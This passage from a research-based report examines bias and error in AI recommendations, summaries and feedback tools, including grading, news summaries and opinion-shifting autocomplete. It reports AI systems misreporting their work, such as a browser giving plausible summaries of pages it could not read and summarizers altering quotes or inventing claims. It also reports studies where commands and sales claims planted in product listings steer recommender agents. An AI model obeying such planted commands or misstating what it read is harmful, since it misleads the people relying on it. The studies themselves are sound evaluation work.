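There is only weak evidence for the strongest claim about feedback loops, which is that they create filter bubbles, where people see more and more content they already agree with and become more extreme. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little sign of filter bubbles. Milli and colleagues add that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other websites, so the recommender may not have led them there.

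Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no effect on polarization. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed what people saw but not their political attitudes. Showing people less content from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

X's algorithm sometimes increased the share of opposing political content in users' feeds, contrary to the filter bubble theory. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Democrats still saw mostly liberal content, and the algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side.

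Feeds can still influence people's political views, though. Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The views of the group that moved became more conservative on policy and current events overall, by 0.12 standard deviations, but their party loyalty and hostility towards the other side did not change. Moving people off the algorithmic feed didn't reverse the shift. If Facebook's algorithm also influences people partly through the accounts they choose to follow, turning it off for a few months would show no effect even if it had changed their views earlier.

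### When an LLM ranks a list

People increasingly ask an LLM to choose among products, hotels or papers. Even if the model has no click records to learn from, it can favour an item because of its position or the words around it.

In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, to rank a list of films for users based on films they had liked. The researchers then reversed the list and asked again. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings order every pair of films the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. Tau averaged 0.67 for lists of ten films and 0.47 for lists of 30, so the two rankings of the longer lists disagreed on about one pair in four. Some of these disagreements would have occurred without the reversal, because an LLM can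 answer the same question differently each time.

Newer models can be much less sensitive to order. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, gave models short lists in which one option was slightly better than the rest. In the shopping task, the best product met every requirement and each of the others missed one. The researchers then moved a worse product to the start or end of the list, or added a misleading phrase to it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change affected how often the model chose the best product.

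| Change to a worse product | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the start or end | +2.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claim of high sales | −24.5 | −24.0 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| False link to a top brand | −9.0 | −10.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Sales pitch, such as "Flash Sale" | +0.5 | −2.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Command to choose this product | +4.5 | −46.0 | −8.5 | −1.5 |

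Position barely affected Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy changed by no more than two points in the shopping task and in similar tests with research papers and job applicants. But a claim of high sales misled it as much as it misled the older models. The drop may be larger than the table shows, because the paper's before-and-after scores, 84.0% and 55.5%, imply a fall of 28.5 points.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the unaltered shopping lists ranged from 72.0% to 94.0% across tests that should have given about the same result. The choices were also deliberately close. When Tang and colleagues made the best job applicant better by two criteria instead of one, GPT-4o chose correctly at least 98% of the time despite the added phrases. High sales can be evidence of quality, but here the popular product lacked something the user had asked for.

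### Preferred shops and websites

An agent that searches the web also sees where each item comes from. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites. To remove the effect of position, they rotated each list so every item appeared once in every place.

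All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. All 12 favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. In some pairs of items, one met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse item in such a pair came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the websites were reversed.

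When Song and colleagues swapped only the shop names and web addresses on pairs of products, GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often under a favoured shop's name than under an avoided one's. For the other models, the difference ranged from 19 to 65 points. Preferring a well-known shop isn't always a mistake, because it might have a better returns policy or more reliable delivery, but the users hadn't asked for those things.

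Training can create such preferences. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models showed almost no preference. If developers train future agents on the choices of current ones, favoured shops will appear in more of the "good" examples, and the preference could grow through a feedback loop.

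### Reducing bias in LLM recommendations

Shuffling the list helps only partly. Bito and colleagues combined rankings from several shuffled lists, which made repeated results for 30 films more alike, raising the average tau from 0.51 to 0.68. But reversing the lists still changed the results about as much as before. Asking the model to pick one film at a time worked better, raising agreement between the original and reversed lists from 0.47 to 0.69. But this method made book recommendations less accurate, and it needs a separate request for every item.

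Shuffling can't remove the effect of a sales claim or a shop's name, because these move with the item. Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to guard against bias and focus on quality, which cut the damage from sales claims in the shopping task from 19.5 points to 8.5. Hiding website names and addresses weakened the preferences that Song and colleagues found but didn't eliminate them. Hiding these details would also remove information that some users want.

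Filling in missing facts can also help. When a product's price was missing, agents sometimes assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, the five models they tested chose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. A developer may therefore get more from finding the actual price than from telling the model to be fair.

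### Brands that never come up

A chatbot can also recommend products from memory, without a list to choose from. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five categories, such as cordless drills and hiking jackets. They repeated each request 40 times per model, with web search turned off.

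Five drill brands appeared in every list, while some large brands, including Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets, never appeared. Ordinary popularity bias doesn't explain this well, because in most categories a brand's prominence among consumers had little connection with how often the models recommended it. How often people searched for a brand on Google was a better predictor, but this doesn't show that searches caused the recommendations.

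Users can get different brands by describing what they need. When the prompts described a buyer's budget and plans, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4% of jacket lists. When the prompts used the brands' marketing language, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models could evidently recommend both brands, but few shoppers would describe their needs that way. Someone who asks for "a hiking jacket" sees five sensible suggestions and has no sign that a suitable brand is missing.

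### Paid placement

Search engines and shopping sites have long sold places in their results. Kennedy and colleagues note that many of the largest shopping platforms have faced accusations of favouring products that earn them more over products that suit the buyer. Chatbots are now taking ads too. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, label them and keep them separate from the answers.

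A labelled ad doesn't change the recommendation if the company keeps advertising separate from ranking. A payment that changes the ranking is harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot scores one hotel at 0.8 for a traveller's request and another at 0.7, and the second hotel pays to raise its score by 0.2, to 0.9. The chatbot now recommends the worse hotel, though every reason it gives may be true.

Sellers may also influence an agent without paying, by putting a sales claim or a hidden command in a product description. Ad labels don't cover this. An auditor could check for paid influence by sending the same requests with payments switched on and off, much as Song and colleagues swapped the shops' names. Only the company can switch payments off, so an outside auditor would need its cooperation.

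## Summaries: omission, overstatement and lost sources

A summary, like a ranked list, doesn't show what it leaves out, such as the numbness on page nine of the notes in the back-pain example. But the reader of a summary can usually check the full document.

### How a summary goes wrong

Older summarizers mostly copied key sentences from a document. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* that copying lowers the risk of factual errors but can produce disjointed text. LLMs write new sentences instead. They select, compress and reword points, and merge statements that were separate in the original. Each of these steps can introduce its own kind of error.

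Suppose these are the minutes of a meeting at a warehouse:

> Forty packers tried a back-support belt for a month, and 12 reported less pain. Most of those 12 had also moved to lighter work. Priya, who ran the trial, said it was too short to justify buying belts. Tom said the supplier's discount ends on Friday.

| Step | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | A dropped caveat | "Twelve packers reported less pain." |
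| Compressing | A finding stated too broadly | "The belt reduces back pain." |
| Rewording | A changed meaning | "Priya said the belts don't work." |
| Merging | A statement given to the wrong person | "Priya and Tom said the trial was too short and the discount ends on Friday." |

A summary can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a manager might read this summary: "In a month-long trial, 12 packers reported less pain with a back-support belt. The supplier's discount ends on Friday." If she read nothing else, she would probably order the belts. She wouldn't know that 28 packers reported no improvement, that lighter work might explain why the other 12 reported less pain, or that the person who ran the trial advised against buying.

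If she doubts a sentence in the summary, she can look for the matching line in the minutes. But nothing in the summary shows her what was omitted, so she would have to read all the minutes to find out, which would use up all the time the summary saved her.

The same problem affects tests of summarizers, which can measure two different things:

accuracy = supported sentences in the summary / all sentences in the summary

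coverage = important points kept / important points in the source

The belt summary has an accuracy of 2/2, or 100%. If the minutes contain five important points (the 12 packers, the other 28, the lighter work, Priya's advice and the deadline), its coverage is 2/5, or 40%. Coverage is harder to measure because somebody must first decide which points are important.

### What summaries leave out

Schott and colleagues checked for omissions in an academic search engine, where an LLM summarized the top five results for each of ten searches. Its instructions were to mention every result. Three raters judged five of the ten summaries by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, fully correct and noted two cases where it left out a result. Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, omitted none, but only two of its summaries were fully correct, and the raters noted wrong or invented study numbers four times. Ten searches are too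 few for reliable rates, but they show that models can differ in the kind of error they make.

Medical experts can judge what a summary should have contained. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each summarized the research on one clinical question. Three LLMs answered the same questions, and the specialists then scored the summaries out of ten without knowing who or what had written them.

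The best of the three models, Anthropic's Sonnet, matched the experts on correctness (9.12 against 9.14). It scored lower on completeness (8.40 against 8.86) and usefulness (7.34 against 8.14), although chance could explain both differences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, did significantly worse than the experts on completeness and usefulness. The reviewers preferred the expert's summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, and they valued details such as medication doses. The experts may have done better partly because they could draw on full papers and their own patients, while the models worked from abstracts.

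*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately when they read an AI summary instead of the original. The experimenters thought this might be because the summaries left out critical details.

### Overstated science

Research papers often limit their conclusions to the people studied, and a summary can lose those limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

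- dropping the quantity, so that a result about some participants becomes a claim about a whole group, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- moving from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain";
- turning a finding into advice, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When ChatGPT running GPT-4o summarized the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. When the researchers explicitly told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose to 80. The same instruction increased broad conclusions in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, so a designer can't assume that asking for accuracy will help.

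People also overstate science, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the LLMs' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors about 100 medical articles. The LLMs' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this is a ratio of odds, it doesn't mean that they contained one almost five times as often. If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 83% of the LLMs' would have.

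Some of these changes are harmless. A reader may lose little when a summary switches to the present tense, and other research can justify a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the claims went further than the source, not whether they were true. But someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants to know what that paper found.

The problem also varied between models. The odds of a broad conclusion were not significantly different between the original abstracts and summaries by three versions of Claude, but were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3's summaries as in the abstracts. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. Developers can change the temperature, but people using an ordinary chat window usually can't.

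The newest models in that study date from early 2025. A check of 880 sentences from early 2026 news summaries found that about 4% overstated or overinterpreted the article. News stories and medical papers are too different for this to show that newer models have improved.

### Two verdicts on AI and the news

That check comes from one of two large studies of AI and news that seem to contradict each other. The more critical one is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

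Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. In these, the assistant gave no source, cited one that didn't support the claim, or made a similar error. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

Some answers were out of date. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them gave his date of death in the same answer. Other answers altered quotations. A union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", and Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" but kept the quotation marks. Twelve percent of the answers that contained direct quotes had significant problems with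 those quotes.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reports the more favourable results. In February and March 2026, the researchers opened 13,777 political news articles in three browsers (Chrome, Edge and Comet) and summarized them with each browser's own button or prompt. GPT-5.5 then compared every sentence of the summaries with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted. The share of supported sentences was highest for Edge (88.3%) and lowest for Chrome (76.6%).

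Much of the contrast comes from the different tasks. The assistants had to find sources, choose between them and combine them into an answer, often about a story that was still changing. The browsers only had to condense the open page. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder.

The scoring also differed. The journalists marked a whole answer as faulty if it had one significant problem, including poor sourcing or too little context. Xia and colleagues checked only for factual support and averaged over sentences. Only about a quarter of the summaries they checked had support for every sentence, but many of the unsupported sentences contained errors too small for a journalist to call significant.

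A researcher read 880 of the sentences closely and found 163 that the article contradicted or didn't fully support. The table shows what was wrong with them.

| Problem | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or action attributed to the wrong person or group | 51 | 31% |
| Implied meaning overstated or overinterpreted | 37 | 23% |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 | 17% |
| Background information added by the summarizer | 19 | 12% |
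| Material from elsewhere on the web page | 19 | 12% |
| Invented claim | 9 | 6% |
| Correct statement where the article was wrong | 1 | 1% |

Misattribution was the largest category, though it accounted for fewer than a third of the errors. It often happened when a browser merged "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". Some of these errors were trivial, but the same mistake in meeting minutes could record someone as agreeing to something they had opposed. Few sentences contained invented claims, but the nine in the sample came from nine different summaries, so one summary in ten contained one.

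The scoring behind the favourable result also ignored omissions, so the belt summary would have received full marks. Chrome sometimes returned a plausible summary even when a bot check was blocking the page. The researchers removed more than 600 Chrome summaries of blocked pages before they measured accuracy, so the result doesn't reflect this failure.

AI has probably become better at handling news, but these studies can't show by how much. In the best like-for-like comparison, the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in December 2024 and 37% in mid-2025. Even that comparison mixes paid and free versions of the assistants.

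A summary that merges several web pages can also repeat a falsehood from one of them. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Checking each sentence against its source wouldn't catch this error, because the source is wrong.

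### Unequal treatment

A summary can be accurate and still treat one group worse than another. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took a London council's real notes about 617 older people and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarized both versions.

Gemma, a Google model from 2024, wrote about men's physical and mental health more often and more directly than women's, and it more often played down women's needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a case in which Gemma kept the objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk in the man's summary but wrote about emotional sensitivity and anxiety in the woman's. Meta's Llama 3, also from 2024, showed no significant gender differences on any of the measures.

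Someone who read only the woman's summary might not notice the bias, which appears when the two versions are compared. A council using such a tool normally has only one version. Councils allocate care according to need, so a softer description of a person's needs could mean that person gets less help. But Rickman compared the wording of summaries and did not test whether social workers would have made different decisions. Both LLMs were small enough to run on a home computer, so the result may not hold for the larger models of 2026.

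Newer products can also treat left- and right-leaning articles differently. In the browser study, Edge gave 53% of right-leaning articles a more neutral summary, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet showed no such gap. All three browsers also toned down emotion, including the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it. Many readers may welcome that, but anger can also show how serious an event seemed to the people involved.

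### How summaries influence opinions

Most people see a summary before its source, if they see the source at all. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale after each of three steps. They first read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

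The summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. Negative summaries had the most influence, shifting attitudes by roughly 1.5 points when they came first, while positive ones shifted them by 0.3. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

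Participants often underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. A warning to be sceptical of AI may therefore have little effect on people who believe they are already ignoring the AI.

The experiment exaggerates some of the conflict between summaries and reviews, because the researchers made summaries negative by reversing the claims in real ones. Participants also only imagined buying for a friend, with no money at stake. A summary can influence people without being wrong, since a good summary should change some people's minds.

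*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four publicly debated topics. People who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes closer to its stance than people who saw none, and the difference was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Placement did not significantly affect their support for policies or what they intended to do.

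AI summaries of social media discussions can also lead readers to see polarized threads as balanced, according to a 2026 experiment by Jarod Govers and others that Wang and colleagues cite. A sentence such as "some users agreed, while others raised concerns" could describe a thread split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. Adding the percentage who agreed would show the split, but in the same research it made readers more likely to adopt the majority's view.

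### Fewer visits to the source

Reviews can correct the impression left by a misleading summary only if people read them. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results. According to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, though their actual behavior may differ.

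The effect may be weaker when people need the documents themselves. In a 30-person trial of the academic search engine, Schott and colleagues saw only slightly fewer clicks when a summary was available, and participants rarely expanded it. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which Google's AI summaries attracted attention but did not change how often people clicked.

Readers who wanted one fact and got it correctly from a summary aren't harmed by not visiting the source, but the publisher can lose income. The EBU and BBC report that the *Financial Times* has had a 25% to 30% fall in readers from search, although AI summaries may not explain all of it. If publishers earn less from original reporting, they will eventually produce less of it, leaving less to summarize.

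### Apple's news notifications

In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software combined several BBC News alerts into one notification. It included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. After the BBC complained, Apple promised to label the summaries more clearly, and in January 2025 it suspended them for news and entertainment apps.

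Neither the BBC nor the recipients were in a position to stop this error. The BBC didn't see the notification before it reached people's phones, and recipients had not asked a question or opened an article. The notification appeared under the BBC's name on the lock screen, where many people glance at alerts without opening them. A later correction in the app might not have reached those who read only the alert.

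The summary also saved very little time. A news alert is already an editor's summary in a line or two, so shortening it again removes words the editor thought essential. Readers may also blame the publisher for the errors. In a BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### What designers can do

The most common remedy is to link each sentence of a summary to the passage it is based on. This makes a false sentence easier to catch, and in the experiment on organizations' AI advisers, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. But the reader has to follow the link, and it has to lead to the right place, which it often didn't in the broadcasters' study. Showing the original passage beside the sentence would remove the need to click. Neither design reveals an omission, because the summary has no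 sentence about what it left out.

Quoting key sentences avoids rewording errors, provided that the quotes are real. Ordinary software can check this by searching the source for the exact words, which would have caught the altered complaint about pay cuts. But this search can't show whether a quote represents the source fairly, since "Twelve reported less pain" appears word for word in the minutes but is misleading on its own.

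A designer can reduce omissions by requiring the summary to include certain fields. For a trial, these might be the number of people who did not benefit, other possible explanations and any objections. For a patient's file, they might include new or unexplained symptoms, which would have covered the numbness on page nine. If the model finds nothing for a field, it has to write "none recorded", so that someone can check the statement against the source. The fields help only with omissions that the designer anticipated. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test this approach, but their results suggest that a general request for accuracy is a poor substitute.

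Developers can also test for these failures before release. They can insert an important fact at different places in a set of long documents and count how often the summaries include it. They can also use Rickman's method to compare summaries that should differ only in a name or pronoun. Both tests are easy to repeat whenever the model changes.

Placing the summary after the source reduces its influence on first impressions. This suits a product page, where a shop could show a few reviews first, including one that disagrees with the rest. It works less well for a long patient file, since a doctor who had already read the notes would have little use for the summary. Later placement also reduces the influence of accurate summaries as much as that of misleading ones.

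Some content is best left unsummarized. Summarizing a short message or news alert saves the reader only seconds, while a mistake in the summary can spread before anyone checks it. A browser that can't read a page should report the failure. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study declined only 0.5% of questions, so their developers could make them refuse more often.

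## AI feedback on a person's work

AI feedback is meant to help people revise their own work. Feedback features grade essays, review code, finish a writer's sentences and help managers with performance reviews. The process can fail when the system applies a standard, judges the work against it or comments on it, or when the author revises.

Suppose a manager wants help with a performance review that reads, "Dana's reports are accurate but usually two days late." The company hasn't said how much lateness matters, so the model has to guess. It gives the draft a low score for bluntness, even though the facts are right, and praises the balance of a review that contains no examples. It then suggests, "Dana delivers high-quality work and continues to develop her time management." That sentence could describe many of Dana's coworkers, and she could read it without learning that the late reports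 are a problem.

### How closely AI marks match human marks

Essay grading is the easiest of these features to test, because schools have written standards, called rubrics, and human marks to compare with. Researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two markers) / (average squared gap after pairing their marks at random)

Kappa is 1 when the markers always agree and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Squaring the gap between their scores makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one. Automated scoring usually needs a kappa of at least 0.70.

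Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the GCSE, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners marked each answer, and the LLMs received the question and the mark scheme. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 18 models with downloadable weights a rubric and 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10. They also gave the first 50 essays to four Claude models.

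| Work marked | Study | Best model with human markers | Human markers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE English | Fox and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GCSE maths | Fox and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE sciences | Fox and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| US essays, downloadable models | Rangel and Davalos | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| First 50 US essays, Claude Fable 5.1 | Rangel and Davalos | 0.75 | 0.75 (all essays) |

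In the GCSE subjects, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge of writing. If one examiner gives a story 20 out of 40 and another gives it 26, a model that gives it 23 is three marks from each of them, while they are six marks apart. The English result is also based on only eight questions, and the researchers work for Medly AI, which has a commercial interest in automated marking. The Claude result is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.85.

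A detailed standard doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it as people do, and adding instructions can make the results worse. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an agent grading handwritten university exams had three structured rubric files but still gave 0.68 marks more than the human grader on average. On a twenty-mark exam, two marks are enough to change a student's grade. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword lists generally worked better than detailed guidelines when models scored several qualities of an essay separately.

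AI models also differ in how harshly they grade, so a teacher can't learn a single adjustment that works for all of them. On a six-point scale, the models Rangel and Davalos tested ranged from 0.49 points too harsh to 0.28 points too generous on average. Two models in the DeepSeek-V4 family differed by about a third of a point.

### Too kind to weak work, too hard on strong work

All the models that Rangel and Davalos tested on the full set bunched their scores in the middle. The models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human raters gave those scores to 85%. The models' average score was 4.00 for essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 for essays that people scored 1.

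This produces overgenerous feedback even without sycophancy. A student whose essay deserves the lowest mark is told that it is a little below average, and may see no reason to start again. The best writers are told that their work is only a little above average. An average error near zero can hide both problems because the errors cancel out, as they almost exactly did for Kimi-K2.6.

Length explains part of the gap. Human scores had a 0.73 correlation with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. That model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point above the human scores and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. With grade boundaries set using 100 human-scored essays, a formula based only on word count reached a kappa of 0.69, higher than any of the 18 models reached without that calibration. Agreement with human scores can't show whether the raters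 gave too much credit for length or the longer essays developed their arguments further.

### Marks that vary with the writer's language

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 human-scored essays. The test used 12,100 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam, by people with 11 different first languages. Trained raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, so Gayed could compare writers whose English the raters had judged roughly equal.

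Among essays that the raters had put in the same band, the model gave higher scores to native speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to native speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale that goes up to 5, the average difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. The model moved 52% of the European writers' low-band essays to a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian writers'.

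The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them, yet the model marked Korean speakers down and Spanish speakers up relative to their bands. The bands are wide, so the European essays may have been better than the East Asian ones in the same band. Or the model may respond to sentence patterns and typical errors that the rubric doesn't treat as important.

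A test that changes only the wording rules out the first explanation for any difference in scores. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two downloadable models this way, including Qwen 2.5 72B (2024). Both gave essays lower scores when the phrasing was informal or non-native. In maths and programming, writing "u gotta take away 5" instead of "subtract 5 from both sides" hardly affected the score, since the models could recognize a correct answer either way.

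### Why authors struggle to judge feedback

The main safeguard in most feedback features is that the author decides which comments to follow. But judging a comment takes much the same skill as avoiding the fault it describes.

Suppose a new programmer writes code that refunds a customer. An AI reviewer suggests a clearer variable name and recommends sending the refund request again if the payment service doesn't reply. The second suggestion could refund the customer twice, because the first request may have gone through even though the reply got lost. An experienced colleague would know this, but the new programmer, who needs the review more, is more likely to mistake the suggestion for a sensible precaution.

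In the experiments on decisions, too, people gained most from AI when they were better at the task than it was. Authors' satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of the quality of feedback, especially since people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

Experts' opinions deserve more weight. AAAI, an AI conference, added AI reviews to its human ones and surveyed people about both. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the survey received 5,834 responses and that respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey was optional, and some respondents were authors judging reviews of their own papers.

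### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

Writing assistants give feedback while a person is still writing, by suggesting the next few words. These suggestions can influence what people think as well as what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

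*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two further experiments by members of the same team. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education, and some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. The attitudes of those who got suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text.

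Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and this influenced them less, so new information can't explain the whole effect. The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the AI's side, while the control group didn't.

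The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their views. One reason may be that the suggestions didn't look biased. About three-quarters of the people who received them described them as "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

It isn't clear how the influence works. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) favours something like the second explanation, in which suggestions arrive while people are still forming ideas and anchor what they think of next, but the study could not establish cause and effect.

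The experiments used old models, but a newer one would offer no protection if its developer built in a bias, as the researchers did here. The experiments tested only short-term effects, so participants' opinions may have drifted back later. They also don't show how biased ordinary products are on such questions.

### Writing that becomes more alike

Even a model with no political slant tends to write in certain styles. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and a request for leave. Some participants in each country got suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

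On a similarity scale where 1 means the same, pairs of texts by one Indian and one American writer averaged 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A simple program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the leave requests, which mention no national dishes or holidays, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%.

Most of the convergence was towards American writing. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while a participant using AI wrote about sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, and for a food it was pizza or sushi. Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

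These groups are small, and comparing every pair of texts makes the data look more plentiful than it is. The model dates from 2024, though *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar convergence in the structure of student essays written with AI. The suggestions also saved time, with Indian participants finishing each text in about three minutes instead of more than four and a half. No single writer would notice the sameness, because it shows only when someone compares many people's work.

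### A trial with conference reviewers

The largest test of AI feedback on experts' work was at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for private feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The system checked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It wasn't given the reviewer's scores and didn't change the review. For example, one reviewer who asked about performance on Llama was pointed to a table of Llama results and asked whether it answered the question.

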